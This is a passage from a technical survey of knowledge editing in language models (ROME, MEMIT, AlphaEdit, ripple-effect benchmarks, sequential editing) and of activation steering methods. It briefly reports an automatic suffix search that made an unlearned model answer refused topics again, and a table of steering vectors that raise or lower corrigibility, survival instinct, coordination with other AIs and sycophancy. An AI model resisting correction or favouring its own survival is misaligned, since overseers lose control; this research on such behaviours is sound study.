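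It is also unclear how much of this the edit causes. Ten repetitions of "BBC" might lead even an unedited model to say that Tim Cook works there. A tester should also check how easily the same kinds of text make the unedited model get a true fact wrong.

To see why the old answer returns, Xie and colleagues copied activations from a run with the added text into a run without it. Copying early-layer vectors at the subject's last token made the new answer less probable. Copying later-layer vectors at the end of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one. Some attention heads in those later layers carried the old answer strongly. Switching them off after ROME edits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct lowered the old answer's probability from 57 to 36 per cent, but raised the new answer's only from 16 to 21 per cent.

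This could mean that later attention still retrieves a fact that the edit had only suppressed. But the added text contains the old answer in all three cases, so the heads may be copying "Seattle" from the prompt. Another experiment by Xie and colleagues partly addresses the copying explanation. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to refuse questions on certain topics, then used an automatic search to find suffixes that made it answer again. Such a prompt need not contain the answer. Removing the most important components of the heads' outputs still lowered the answer's probability from 54 to 35 per cent. But the experiment covered only 50 prompts, and unlearning by further training may leave different traces from a ROME edit.

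### Ask what follows from the new fact

If the Space Needle is in Paris, it is also in France. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call such consequences ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains about 5,000 edits with questions for six criteria. Five of them apply to the Space Needle:

| Criterion | Question | Expected answer |
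|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | In which country is the Space Needle? | France |
| Composition with a fact about the new object | Which river flows through the city where the Space Needle stands? | The Seine |
| Composition with a fact about another subject | In which city is the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair? | Paris |
| Subject alias | Where is the Seattle Space Needle? | Paris |
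| Relation specificity | When did the Space Needle open? | 1962, as before |

The answer "France" follows from a rule about locations:

$$(e, \text{location}, o) \wedge (o, \text{location}, z) \Rightarrow (e, \text{location}, z)$$

with the Space Needle as $e$, Paris as $o$ and France as $z$. The sixth criterion, preservation, concerns relations that can have several objects. An edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling should not make the model forget Tyka Nelson, the sibling it already knew about.

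Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the targeted fact but did poorly on most of the criteria. Larger models handled ripple effects better. Edits to well-known subjects led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave the best results.

*MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a test with questions that require chaining two to four facts. In an example from *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025), one edit makes Lou Pearlman a citizen of India and another makes Taloga the capital of India, so the model should name Taloga as the capital of Pearlman's country. MQuAKE's scoring is generous because each question has three wordings and one right answer counts as success. For methods that split a question into steps, *PokeMQA* (2023) adds a stricter score that also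 requires every intermediate answer to be right. Without this requirement, a model could get credit for answering "the Seine" without first placing the Space Needle in Paris.

The position of the edited fact in the chain may also matter. For GPT-J, *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates 240 questions that use the edited fact in the first step from 359 that use it in the second. The river question uses the tower's location in the first step, while the World's Fair question uses it in the second. The World's Fair question should be harder for ROME because the prompt doesn't contain the tower's name, which produces the edited key.

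In more recent results, editing weights helps with some consequences of the new fact and hardly at all with others. The table gives the percentage of questions LLaMA-3-8B answered correctly, as reported in *Precise Localization of Memories*. "Reasoning" covers questions that combine the new fact with others. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights.

| Method | Aliases | Logical generalisation | Reasoning |
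|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.1 | 21.7 | 22.8 |
| ROME | 74.6 | 21.2 | 34.5 |
| MEMIT | 72.6 | 20.7 | 31.9 |
| FiNE | 89.6 | 22.4 | 38.3 |
| LoRA | 79.5 | 23.2 | 45.6 |
| New fact in the prompt | 60.3 | 41.3 | 38.6 |

ROME edits left logical generalisation unchanged. Putting the fact in the prompt nearly doubled it, even though the model then gave the new answer only 61.8 per cent of the time. In LLaMA-2-7B, where the prompt always produced the new answer, logical generalisation reached 70.2 per cent with the prompt, compared with 25.8 per cent after ROME edits. As with reversed facts, a general inability to reason cannot fully explain why the edits fail.

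*ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts, also calls logical generalisation the most challenging kind of ripple effect. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes predicting which related facts an edit will also update by comparing their gradients with that of the edited fact. The idea is that an edit should carry over when both facts depend on the weights in similar ways.

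Comparing methods also requires care, because a model can be expected to draw conclusions from a new fact only if it has learned that fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applied RippleEdits to 100 edits and scored the consequences only for edits that passed a first check, which left between 18 and 99 edits depending on the model and method. The paper warns against comparing these scores directly, since a method might do well on 18 easy facts and fail on the rest. A tester should report both how many edits passed and how well their consequences held.

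### Leave out questions with no right answer

France and the Seine are the right answers no matter how the Space Needle came to be in Paris. The answer about the World's Fair depends on the tower's history. If workers moved the tower after 1962, the fair still took place in Seattle. If the tower has always stood in Paris, the fair may have taken place there too. Or someone may have built the tower for another reason, in which case "the tower built for the 1962 World's Fair" no longer describes it.

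In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) treat editing as belief revision, the philosophical question of how a rational person should change their beliefs on learning something new. Learning that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots does not tell us whether both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but it is often unclear which world that is.

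RippleEdits has the same difficulty. Cohen and colleagues write that moving Rome from Italy to France would change the language spoken there, but residents can keep their language when a border moves.

The edit also lacks context. In Hase and colleagues' example, "The Space Needle is in London", an editing method receives only the prompt and its answer, with no source, evidence or earlier conversation. A person who heard the sentence could ask whether the speaker meant a replica. Even with more context, the right conclusion depends on the model's existing beliefs. There is more reason to conclude that the World's Fair was also in London if those beliefs imply that the tower can't be moved than if they imply that it can.

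These problems are worst for invented facts, because a tester can look up most of the consequences of a real change. RippleEdits therefore includes facts recently added to the database Wikidata, and MQuAKE has a set of real changes over time. But real updates can also have uncertain consequences. Hase and colleagues point out that learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. They also want to test drastic edits, such as making the moon out of cheese, to check that a model's core beliefs can change, though nobody knows what else would be true in such a world.

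To test the Space Needle edit, it is sensible to keep only the questions whose answers hold on every plausible reading, or to say in the prompt whether the tower moved. Hase and colleagues instead built an artificial setting in which every question has a definite answer. They trained a language model from scratch on noisy sentences generated from Wikidata facts, and fitted a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities by fixed rules, to the same data. For each edit, the Bayesian model gives the exact probability that every related fact should now have. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these. The setting is much simpler than the world commercial models learn about, but the result shows that edits can fail to carry over to related facts even when it is clear what should follow.

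## Making many edits to one model

Most of the editing results so far concern one fact at a time, but keeping a model up to date requires thousands of changes to the same copy. An organisation can collect these changes and compute a single update for all of them (batch editing), or apply each one as it arrives (sequential editing). With the usual methods, a model can still work after a batch of 10,000 edits, but it breaks down after far fewer edits if they are applied one at a time.

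### One objective for many facts

ROME forces the matrix to return the new value exactly. MEMIT, its successor, treats new and old facts alike, as key-value pairs that the matrix should fit as closely as possible. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write its objective with a weight for each group:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = \lambda_1\|(W_0+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \lambda_2\|(W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

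Here $W_0$ is the original matrix and $\Delta$ is the change to it. The columns of $K$ and $V$ are the new keys and values, and the columns of $K_0$ and $V_0$ are the keys and values to preserve.

The preserved values are the ones the matrix already returns, so $V_0 = W_0K_0$ and the second term is just $\lambda_2\|\Delta K_0\|^2$. If $R = V - W_0K$ stands for the gaps between the new values and the present outputs, the first term is $\lambda_1\|\Delta K - R\|^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

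$$\Delta\,(\lambda_1KK^T + \lambda_2C) = \lambda_1RK^T, \qquad C = K_0K_0^T$$

and therefore

$$\Delta = \lambda_1RK^T(\lambda_1KK^T + \lambda_2C)^{-1}$$

$C$ is the matrix that ROME estimates from Wikipedia. Its scale cancels out in ROME, but here it helps determine how strongly the update protects old outputs.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, $W_0$ was the identity matrix, $C$ had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the edit had to make the key $(1, 1)$ return $(3, 1)$. With $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, MEMIT's update is

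$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.22 & 0.89 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the key returns $(2.11, 1)$, a little over half of the way. With $\lambda_1 = 10$ it returns $(2.85, 1)$. As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, the update approaches ROME's.

Edits can also conflict. Two new facts about the Space Needle, for example, have almost the same key but need different values. A least-squares fit maps that key to roughly the average of the two values, which may express neither fact. Liu and colleagues list conflicting edits among the field's unsolved problems.

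### Spreading the change over several layers

MEMIT changes several neighbouring layers, such as layers 4 to 8 in Llama-3-8B. It first searches for a vector $z$ at the subject's last token that would make the model give the new answer if it appeared after the last of these layers, $L$. Then it works upwards from the lowest layer. At each layer $l$, the update should supply

$$r^{(l)} = \frac{z - h^{(L)}}{L - l + 1}$$

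where $h^{(L)}$ is the vector that the model currently computes after layer $L$. With five layers, the first update aims for a fifth of the gap, the second for a quarter of what remains, and the last for all of it. The program recomputes the activations after each update, because a change to layer 4 also changes the keys that enter layer 5. Liu and colleagues cite several recent studies that found this way of dividing the change suboptimal.

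### Using only free directions

If $\lambda_2$ grows without limit instead, the update may not change the output for any preserved key. It can then use only directions at right angles to all of those keys. Let $P$ be the projection that keeps the part of a vector lying in these free directions and removes the rest. Liu and colleagues show that the update becomes

$$\Delta = RK^TP\,(PKK^TP)^\dagger$$

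where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it is not zero. AlphaEdit is built on this projection, with a small extra term that keeps the inversion stable.

Suppose that $(1, 0)$ is the only protected key in the example. The projection sets the first entry of a vector to zero, so $k = (1, 1)$ becomes $(0, 1)$. The gap is $(2, 0)$ as before, and the update is

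$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited matrix returns $(3, 1)$ for the new key and still returns $(1, 0)$ for the protected one. But the edit used the only free direction. If the new key is now protected as well, the two protected keys span the plane, so any further edit must change the output for at least one of them.

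Llama-3-8B has more room for edits, since its keys have 14,336 entries. However, ordinary text may use every direction to some extent, leaving none strictly free. Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) explain in *LOKI* that AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as free if the preserved keys use it less than some threshold. Its protection is approximate and depends on the sample of text. They report that collecting the statistics for Llama-3-8B-Instruct took about 56 hours on one graphics processor, although Gupta and colleagues' results for MEMIT suggest that a much smaller sample might be enough.

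### Why a sequence of edits damages a model

Sequential editing can make a model forget earlier edits and lose its general abilities. The small example shows how forgetting happens. After the first edit, let a second one require the key $(0, 1)$ to return $(0, 5)$. If the editor protects only $(1, 0)$ again, it uses the same free direction, and the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

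The second edit succeeds, but the first key, $(1, 1)$, now returns $(1, 5)$ instead of $(3, 1)$. Computing both edits together would not satisfy both. The best joint fit returns $(2, 3)$ for the first key and $(1, 3)$ for the second, halfway between what the two edits need. Batch editing does better with real models because a joint fit can use their thousands of directions to reduce interference between edits.

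General abilities degrade because each update slightly changes the outputs for keys it should not affect. These changes accumulate, so later layers receive activations increasingly unlike those they were trained on.

Liu and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one at a time. With both sequential MEMIT and AlphaEdit, edits stopped succeeding after about 2,000, and the model could no longer reliably classify the sentiment of sentences. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits.

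To explain the difference, they compare three update rules. A history-agnostic rule, such as plain MEMIT, protects only the original keys. A history-regularised rule, such as AlphaEdit's, also protects the keys of earlier edits. A batch-equivalent rule gives the same matrix as making all the edits so far in a single batch. For each rule, they derive an upper limit on how much the matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) can grow over $t$ edits.

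| Update rule | Limit on growth after $t$ edits | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| History-agnostic | $\dfrac{C_r}{2\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,t$ | Linear |
| History-regularised | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}(1+\log t)$ | Logarithmic |
| Batch-equivalent | $\dfrac{C_rC_k}{\alpha}$ | Constant |

$C_k$ is the maximum length of a key, $C_r$ is the maximum length of a gap, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $C$, and $\alpha$ is larger when keys are spread more evenly over all directions.

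Liu and colleagues use an example with a single weight to show that the limits can be reached. Suppose the preserved key is 1, and every edit also has the key 1 and is meant to raise the output by 1. The history-agnostic rule adds 0.5 each time, so the weight has grown by 500 after 1,000 edits. The history-regularised rule adds $1/(t+1)$ at edit $t$, which comes to about 6.5 over the same 1,000 edits. The batch-equivalent rule gives a total change of $t/(t+1)$ after $t$ edits, which never exceeds 1.

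This is a worst case, because the first two rules overshoot by repeating the full request even after the output has risen. An editor that measured the gap again before each edit would stop near 1. The limits also hold only if keys and gaps never exceed a fixed length. When Liu and colleagues added history protection to MEMIT, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, far faster than a logarithm. As they note, this doesn't contradict the theory, because keys and gaps can lengthen as the weights grow, but for the same reason the limits can't rule out a collapse. Their experiments do confirm the theory's prediction of the order in which the three rules fail.

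Other methods trim each update after computing it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero. Liu and colleagues applied four of these methods to AlphaEdit without its history protection, and the methods delayed the collapse by only a few hundred edits.

### A sequential update that matches the batch

The batch solution for the first $j$ edits has the form $\Delta_j = B_jA_j^{-1}$, with

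$$A_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i\le j}k_ik_i^T + \lambda_2C, \qquad B_j = \lambda_1\sum_{i\le j}r_ik_i^T$$

where $r_i = v_i - W_0k_i$ is the gap measured against the original weights. A new edit with key $k$ and gap $r$ adds $\lambda_1kk^T$ to $A_j$ and $\lambda_1rk^T$ to $B_j$. Since $B_j = \Delta_jA_j$ and $A_j = A_{j+1} - \lambda_1kk^T$, the new solution is

$$\Delta_{j+1} = \big(\Delta_jA_j + \lambda_1rk^T\big)A_{j+1}^{-1} = \Delta_j + \lambda_1(r - \Delta_jk)\,k^TA_{j+1}^{-1}$$

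The term $\Delta_jk$ is what earlier edits already contribute to the output for this key, and subtracting it leaves the remaining gap. Without the subtraction, the update rule is the history-regularised one. The editor does not have to store every past edit, because the fixed-size matrices $A$ and $B$ summarise them.

The table gives percentages for this version of MEMIT on Qwen3-8B, after CounterFact edits made one at a time. An edit succeeds if the new object is the model's top prediction, which is a stricter test than CounterFact's original one. MMLU tests general knowledge.

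| Edits | Success | Paraphrases | Other facts | Sentiment | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 83.0 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 84.0 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 81.5 | 70.5 |

The model kept most of its general abilities. Even an undamaged model scores low on the test of other facts, because the expected answer must be its first choice. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and failed to insert any new facts scored only 21.6 per cent. But the drop from 11.3 to 8.8 in Qwen is still a loss of about a fifth. The weights also kept growing, with the norm in layer 4 rising from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000.

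How the program computes the update affects the result. The fastest version updates the inverse of $A$ step by step and took about 9 hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, compared with 16 for sequential MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit. But its rounding errors accumulate, and on Qwen3-8B its success after 10,000 CounterFact edits was 81.2 per cent, against 91.3 for a true batch. Only a slower version, which computes the weights afresh from $W_0$, $A$ and $B$ at every step, matched the batch exactly.

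The equivalence also holds only if edits to one layer don't change the keys and gaps in another. Liu and colleagues' main experiments edit several layers but treat them as independent, which MEMIT's original procedure does not. When they tested MEMIT's procedure on CounterFact, success was 89.7 per cent if they computed every target from the original model, 93.8 per cent if they computed each target from the current, already edited model, and 92.1 per cent for the batch. The current-model version also beat the batch on zsRE, by 98.3 per cent to 91.3, so a sequential method can outperform the batch.

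### Many edits and free writing

Liu and colleagues' tests do not let the model write its own answer. Yang and colleagues had shown how far scores fall when it does, even after a single edit. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, made the same comparison after 1,000 successive edits from a corrected version of MQuAKE. The table shows how often, in per cent, the edit held on the original prompts, first with the right answer fed in token by token and then with the model writing freely.

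| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, answer fed in | Llama-3.1-8B, free writing | Qwen2.5-7B, answer fed in | Qwen2.5-7B, free writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 14.0 |
| r-ROME | 2.6 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 4.4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 3.5 | 34.9 | 5.0 |
| WISE | 47.9 | 19.3 | 51.2 | 27.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 91.2 | 60.4 | 98.6 | 20.1 |
| GLIME | 93.7 | 83.0 | 95.8 | 77.2 |

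GLIME is Jung and colleagues' own method. In free writing, the other six methods averaged about 16 per cent with Llama and 11 per cent with Qwen. AlphaEdit's result on Qwen shows how misleading the easier test can be, but the form of the prompt may explain part of the fall. The edited prompts were unfinished sentences, while the paraphrases were questions. AlphaEdit scored higher on the paraphrases, at 38.9 per cent, perhaps because a model trained to follow instructions handles questions better than sentence fragments.

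Even GLIME's edits seldom carried over to questions that require several steps. Llama answered 18.4 per cent of these correctly after GLIME edits and 7.9 per cent after AlphaEdit. Both methods left general abilities largely intact. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the unedited model scored 80.2 per cent, and the models edited with GLIME and AlphaEdit both scored 77.2. The model edited with MEMIT scored 24.4, about the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four answers.

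### Other ways to keep changing the weights

Several methods from 2026 replace the closed-form update with gradient descent under constraints, so they are closer to careful fine-tuning than to ROME.

GLIME trains the MLPs in layers 4 to 8 on the new fact, on a few replayed old edits, and on pairs of better and worse responses to unrelated requests. These pairs help the model keep writing well while it learns the fact. GLIME also removes from each gradient the directions that mattered for earlier edits. When Jung and colleagues left out the response pairs, success on the edited prompts barely changed, at 82.6 per cent, but accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the edited facts fell from 63.3 to 1.4 per cent. Without replay, success on the edited prompts fell to 65.7 per cent. In a longer run on zsRE, AlphaEdit's scores dropped sharply after about 3,000 edits, while GLIME's held up much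 better through 5,000.

LOKI avoids the 56 hours of preparation because it needs only the model's weights. AlphaEdit restricts updates to directions that the preserved keys don't use, whereas LOKI restricts them to directions that the weight matrix maps to zero. Llama-3-8B's matrix maps 14,336 inputs to 4,096 outputs, so there must be at least 10,240 such directions. Eskandar and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that these include every direction that the training keys never used. LOKI's protection is weaker than AlphaEdit's, though, because the matrix may also map to zero some directions that the training keys did use, and an update in those directions changes the outputs for old keys.

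After 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LOKI averaged 0.89 across edit success, paraphrases and other facts, compared with 0.76 for AlphaEdit. MEMIT's average had already fallen to 0.02 after 100 edits. On a small test using facts from after GPT-J's training, WISE did better than LOKI, averaging 0.78 to LOKI's 0.72.

LOKI also chooses the layers separately for each edit, using a statistical measure of how closely a layer's activations depend on the model's input and output. When LOKI used AlphaEdit's fixed layers instead, its average fell from 0.89 to 0.77. However, LOKI mostly picked later layers than AlphaEdit uses, so a fixed set of later layers might have achieved much of the improvement. The result therefore may not contradict the earlier finding that choosing a layer for every fact gains little.

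*HiEdit* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to choose which layers to change for each edit and another to compute the updates. RLEdit, an earlier method, trains a network to produce updates for long sequences of edits. *HiEdit* reports an average improvement of 8.48 per cent over RLEdit while changing half as many layers per edit.

These results are hard to combine into one ranking, because the same baselines score very differently from paper to paper. Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuning had fallen to zero on every score by 300 edits. In Eskandar and colleagues' test, a fine-tuned Llama still gave the new answer 83 per cent of the time after 1,000 edits, although its score on other facts had dropped to 11 per cent. Liu and colleagues trained small added matrices and merged them into the model after each edit, so the two papers tested different procedures. RLEdit was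 designed for tens of thousands of edits, but it scored zero after 6,000 in Liu and colleagues' test, where edits were made one at a time, a harder setting than making them in groups. A claim that a method "collapses" after some number of edits is therefore reliable only for the settings in which it was tested.

### Leaving the weights alone

Another option is to store new facts outside the original weights and use them when they are relevant to a question. Liu and colleagues compared five such methods with a batch-equivalent version of AlphaEdit after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. IKE puts the new fact and some worked examples in the prompt. SERAC uses a classifier to send relevant questions to a separate memory. GRACE replaces an activation that closely matches a stored key. WISE and MEMOIR train added weights to hold the edits.

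| Method | Success | Paraphrases | Other facts | Seconds per edit at inference | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 100.0 | 51.2 | 21.1 | 1.28 | 46 GB |
| SERAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 0.62 | 37 GB |
| GRACE | 100.0 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 0.55 | 36 GB |
| WISE | 97.2 | 22.5 | 15.8 | 0.38 | 37 GB |
| MEMOIR | 78.1 | 40.2 | 21.5 | 0.47 | 39 GB |
| AlphaEdit, batch-equivalent | 92.5 | 71.4 | 20.8 | 0.32 | 36 GB |

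The edited weights handled paraphrases best and did not slow inference. IKE was reliable on the original prompts but slower, since the model has to process a longer text each time. It also depends on how well the model can use its prompt, and IKE's success fell to 61.0 per cent on GPT-2 XL.

A model's behaviour can change even if its original weights are kept. In Jung and colleagues' test of general abilities, the model with WISE's added memory followed instructions correctly 20.9 per cent of the time, down from 53.2 per cent before editing.

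Retrieval can do much better than this table suggests if the system checks whether a stored fact is relevant. Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, describe such a system, LightEdit. It stores each new fact as a sentence and retrieves the closest matches to a question. A small language model then judges which of these matches the question actually needs. If it selects none, the unedited model answers as usual. Otherwise the selected facts go into the prompt, and the program makes the old answer less likely:

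$$\log p'(x_1) = \log p(x_1 \mid \text{facts}, \text{question}) - \alpha\,\ell_{prior}$$

Here $x_1$ is the first token of the answer, $\ell_{prior}$ is the log probability of the old answer's first token without the new facts, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

On zsRE, LightEdit scored 95.4 per cent on the edited questions, 94.8 on paraphrases and 99.7 on keeping other answers unchanged. AlphaEdit scored 91.4, 57.3 and 37.9. On RippleEdits, LightEdit scored 96.3 per cent for generality and AlphaEdit 48.2. But retrieval systems can depend heavily on their training data. RECIPE, an earlier one, averaged 93.8 per cent on zsRE but 54.7 on RippleEdits. LightEdit's small model also needs training, and the system cannot apply an edit when it fails to retrieve the right fact.

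### Choosing a method for facts

For facts that change often, retrieval is usually the better choice. The operator can correct or delete an entry in the memory without changing the model, and errors do not accumulate in the weights. Models also draw more conclusions from a fact in the prompt than from one written into their weights, as the tests of reversed facts and ripple effects showed. However, the operator must run the memory alongside the model and accept longer prompts.

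Editing the weights makes sense when the model has to contain the facts itself, for instance if other people will download it and run it without the memory. The safest approach is to collect the changes and compute them as a batch from the original weights. If changes cannot wait, a batch-equivalent update is better than repeated MEMIT or AlphaEdit edits, and the operator should keep the original matrices and check general abilities regularly. The choice of method matters less for a handful of corrections. In Eskandar and colleagues' test, ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and plain fine-tuning all averaged at least 0.95 after one edit to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but after ten edits ROME had fallen to 0.54 and MEMIT to 0.69.

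Fine-tuning suits material that does not split into separate facts, such as long documents or several connected statements about one subject. Locate-then-edit methods run into conflicting values for the same key on such material. To protect other knowledge, the training data should also include older material and examples of good general responses, as GLIME's does. An operator could also serve recent facts through retrieval and occasionally update the weights with a batch of those that prove stable.

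## Finding a direction that stands for a behaviour

Most methods find a steering vector by comparing the model's activations on texts that show a behaviour, such as formal writing, with its activations on texts that don't. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) calls such contrast pairs standard practice but also an inherent limitation of existing methods.

### From contrast pairs to a vector

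To find a direction that stands for a behaviour, a researcher first defines the behaviour narrowly enough that two readers would agree on which of two texts shows it. Formality, for instance, could mean using polite, complete sentences without slang to give the same information as a casual version. The researcher then assembles contrast pairs, such as "Could you please send me the report?" and "Hey, send me that report." The model processes every text while the program records the residual stream at one layer, often at the last token. The researcher computes a direction from these activations and tests it on texts that were not used to compute it.

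Suppose that activations have only two entries, that two formal texts give (2, 1) and (4, 1), and that their casual partners give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The formal mean is (3, 1) and the casual mean is (1, 2), so the difference of means is

$$v = (3, 1) - (1, 2) = (2, -1)$$

The dot product of $v$ with an activation can be used to detect formality. The point halfway between the two means, (2, 1.5), scores 2.5, so anything above 2.5 counts as formal. A new formal text at (3, 0) scores 6 and a new casual one at (2, 3) scores 1, so the detector classifies both correctly. Adding $v$ to the casual mean gives the formal mean, but whether the model then writes more formally depends on the later layers, and testing this requires generating text.

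Other methods can produce quite different directions from the same four activations:

| Method | Direction |
|---|---|
| First pair alone | (1, 0) |
| Second pair alone | (3, −2) |
| Difference of means | (2, −1) |
| First principal component of the paired differences | (1, −1) or (−1, 1) |
| The same, with the sign of every second difference flipped | (2, −1) or (−2, 1) |
| Linear classifier with the widest margin | (1, 0) |

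### A single pair of prompts

The simplest method needs only one pair of contrasting prompts. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues developed it on GPT-2 XL and called it Activation Addition, or ActAdd (*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, 2023). They ran "Love" and "Hate" through the model and, at a chosen layer, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations token by token. They multiplied the result by a steering strength and added it to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

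They measured the effect most thoroughly with a vector for weddings, made by subtracting the activations for a blank prompt from those for "weddings". At the best layer, over 90 per cent of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. The vector also made the model better at predicting existing sentences about weddings, lowering its perplexity to 0.875 of the original value. It had little effect on other sentences, where the ratio was 0.994.

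The subtraction removes what the two prompts have in common, such as being a single word at the start of a text. When Turner and colleagues subtracted a blank prompt, instead of "Hate", from "Love", the example they report failed. The comparison isn't clean, because they added this vector at layer 10, although they had found that layer 6 worked best for love.

The vectors do more than insert a word. Adding the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" at layer 20 made the text angrier when the difference was also taken at layer 20. It hardly made the text angrier when the difference was taken before the first layer, where it reflects only the words themselves. The effect therefore depends on something the first 20 layers compute.

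These early demonstrations are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. Turner and colleagues printed the most compelling of three completions for each example. When they repeated the examples on Llama-13B, the vectors for anger and harm did not work, and neither did a vector made from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in France". That last vector had made GPT-2 XL write that people go to the Vatican to see the tower.

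They also asked a newer model, OPT, to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. The love vector raised success on negative reviews from 44.5 to 56.4 per cent, but the disfluency score rose from 9.4 to 21.

### Averaging over many pairs

A single pair also differs in ways that have nothing to do with the behaviour. In the example, the two pairs give (1, 0) and (3, −2), and nothing in either vector shows which part is formality. Averaging over many pairs reduces the differences that vary at random from pair to pair. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, computed

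$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-) \in D} \big[a(p, c_+) - a(p, c_-)\big]$$

where $p$ is a question, $c_+$ and $c_-$ are answers with and without the behaviour, and $a$ is the activation at the answer. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) treats a single pair as the special case in which $D$ has one member, although ActAdd keeps a separate vector for each token.

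Panickssery and colleagues made pairs of texts from multiple-choice questions. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with "Yes" as option A and "No" as option B. The two texts in a pair are identical except for the answer letter at the end, where the program records the activation.

The researchers made vectors for seven behaviours and tested each vector on 50 new questions. The table shows the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat assigned to the answer that showed the behaviour. Corrigibility here means accepting correction or changes by humans, and sycophancy means agreeing with the user regardless of the truth.

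| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Six of the seven vectors worked in both directions. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered sycophancy, which fits poorly with the paper's claim of consistent steering for all behaviours.

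Averaging over many pairs has become the usual choice. According to Wehner and colleagues, later studies found that larger sets of pairs give better vectors than a single pair. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) also uses the difference of means, a simple and well-supported method, for its steering vectors.

### Principal components

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for directions that did not depend on human labels. They put texts into a template about the amount of some concept, such as truthfulness, in each text and recorded the activation at the last token. They then paired the activations, took the difference within each pair and computed the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. Sets of 5 to 128 texts were usually enough.

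Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average, which is a problem if every difference points from casual to formal. In the example, the differences (1, 0) and (3, −2) have the average (2, −1), which is the vector we want to find. Subtracting it leaves (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so the first component describes how the pairs differ from each other instead of what they share. For behaviours such as lying, Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every second difference. This gives (1, 0) and (−3, 2), which become (2, −1) and (−2, 1) after subtracting their average. The first component then lies along the difference of means.

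The two methods always agree with two pairs, but they can disagree with more. A principal component gives extra weight to pairs with large differences and may follow another property that varies a lot, such as length. Its sign is also arbitrary, so somebody must check which end is formal. Zou and colleagues used a few labelled examples to choose the sign and the layer.

Zou and colleagues' main result on truthfulness concerns detection, and they tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability was correct 32.3 per cent of the time, on average across three Llama 2 chat models. Choosing the answer whose activation scored highest along the truthfulness direction raised this average to between 56.8 and 60.7 per cent, depending on which texts were used to find the direction. The models' activations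 therefore contain information about truth that their most probable answers don't reflect. However, Zou and colleagues warn that a direction that works for detecting a concept may not work for controlling it.

### Probes at selected attention heads

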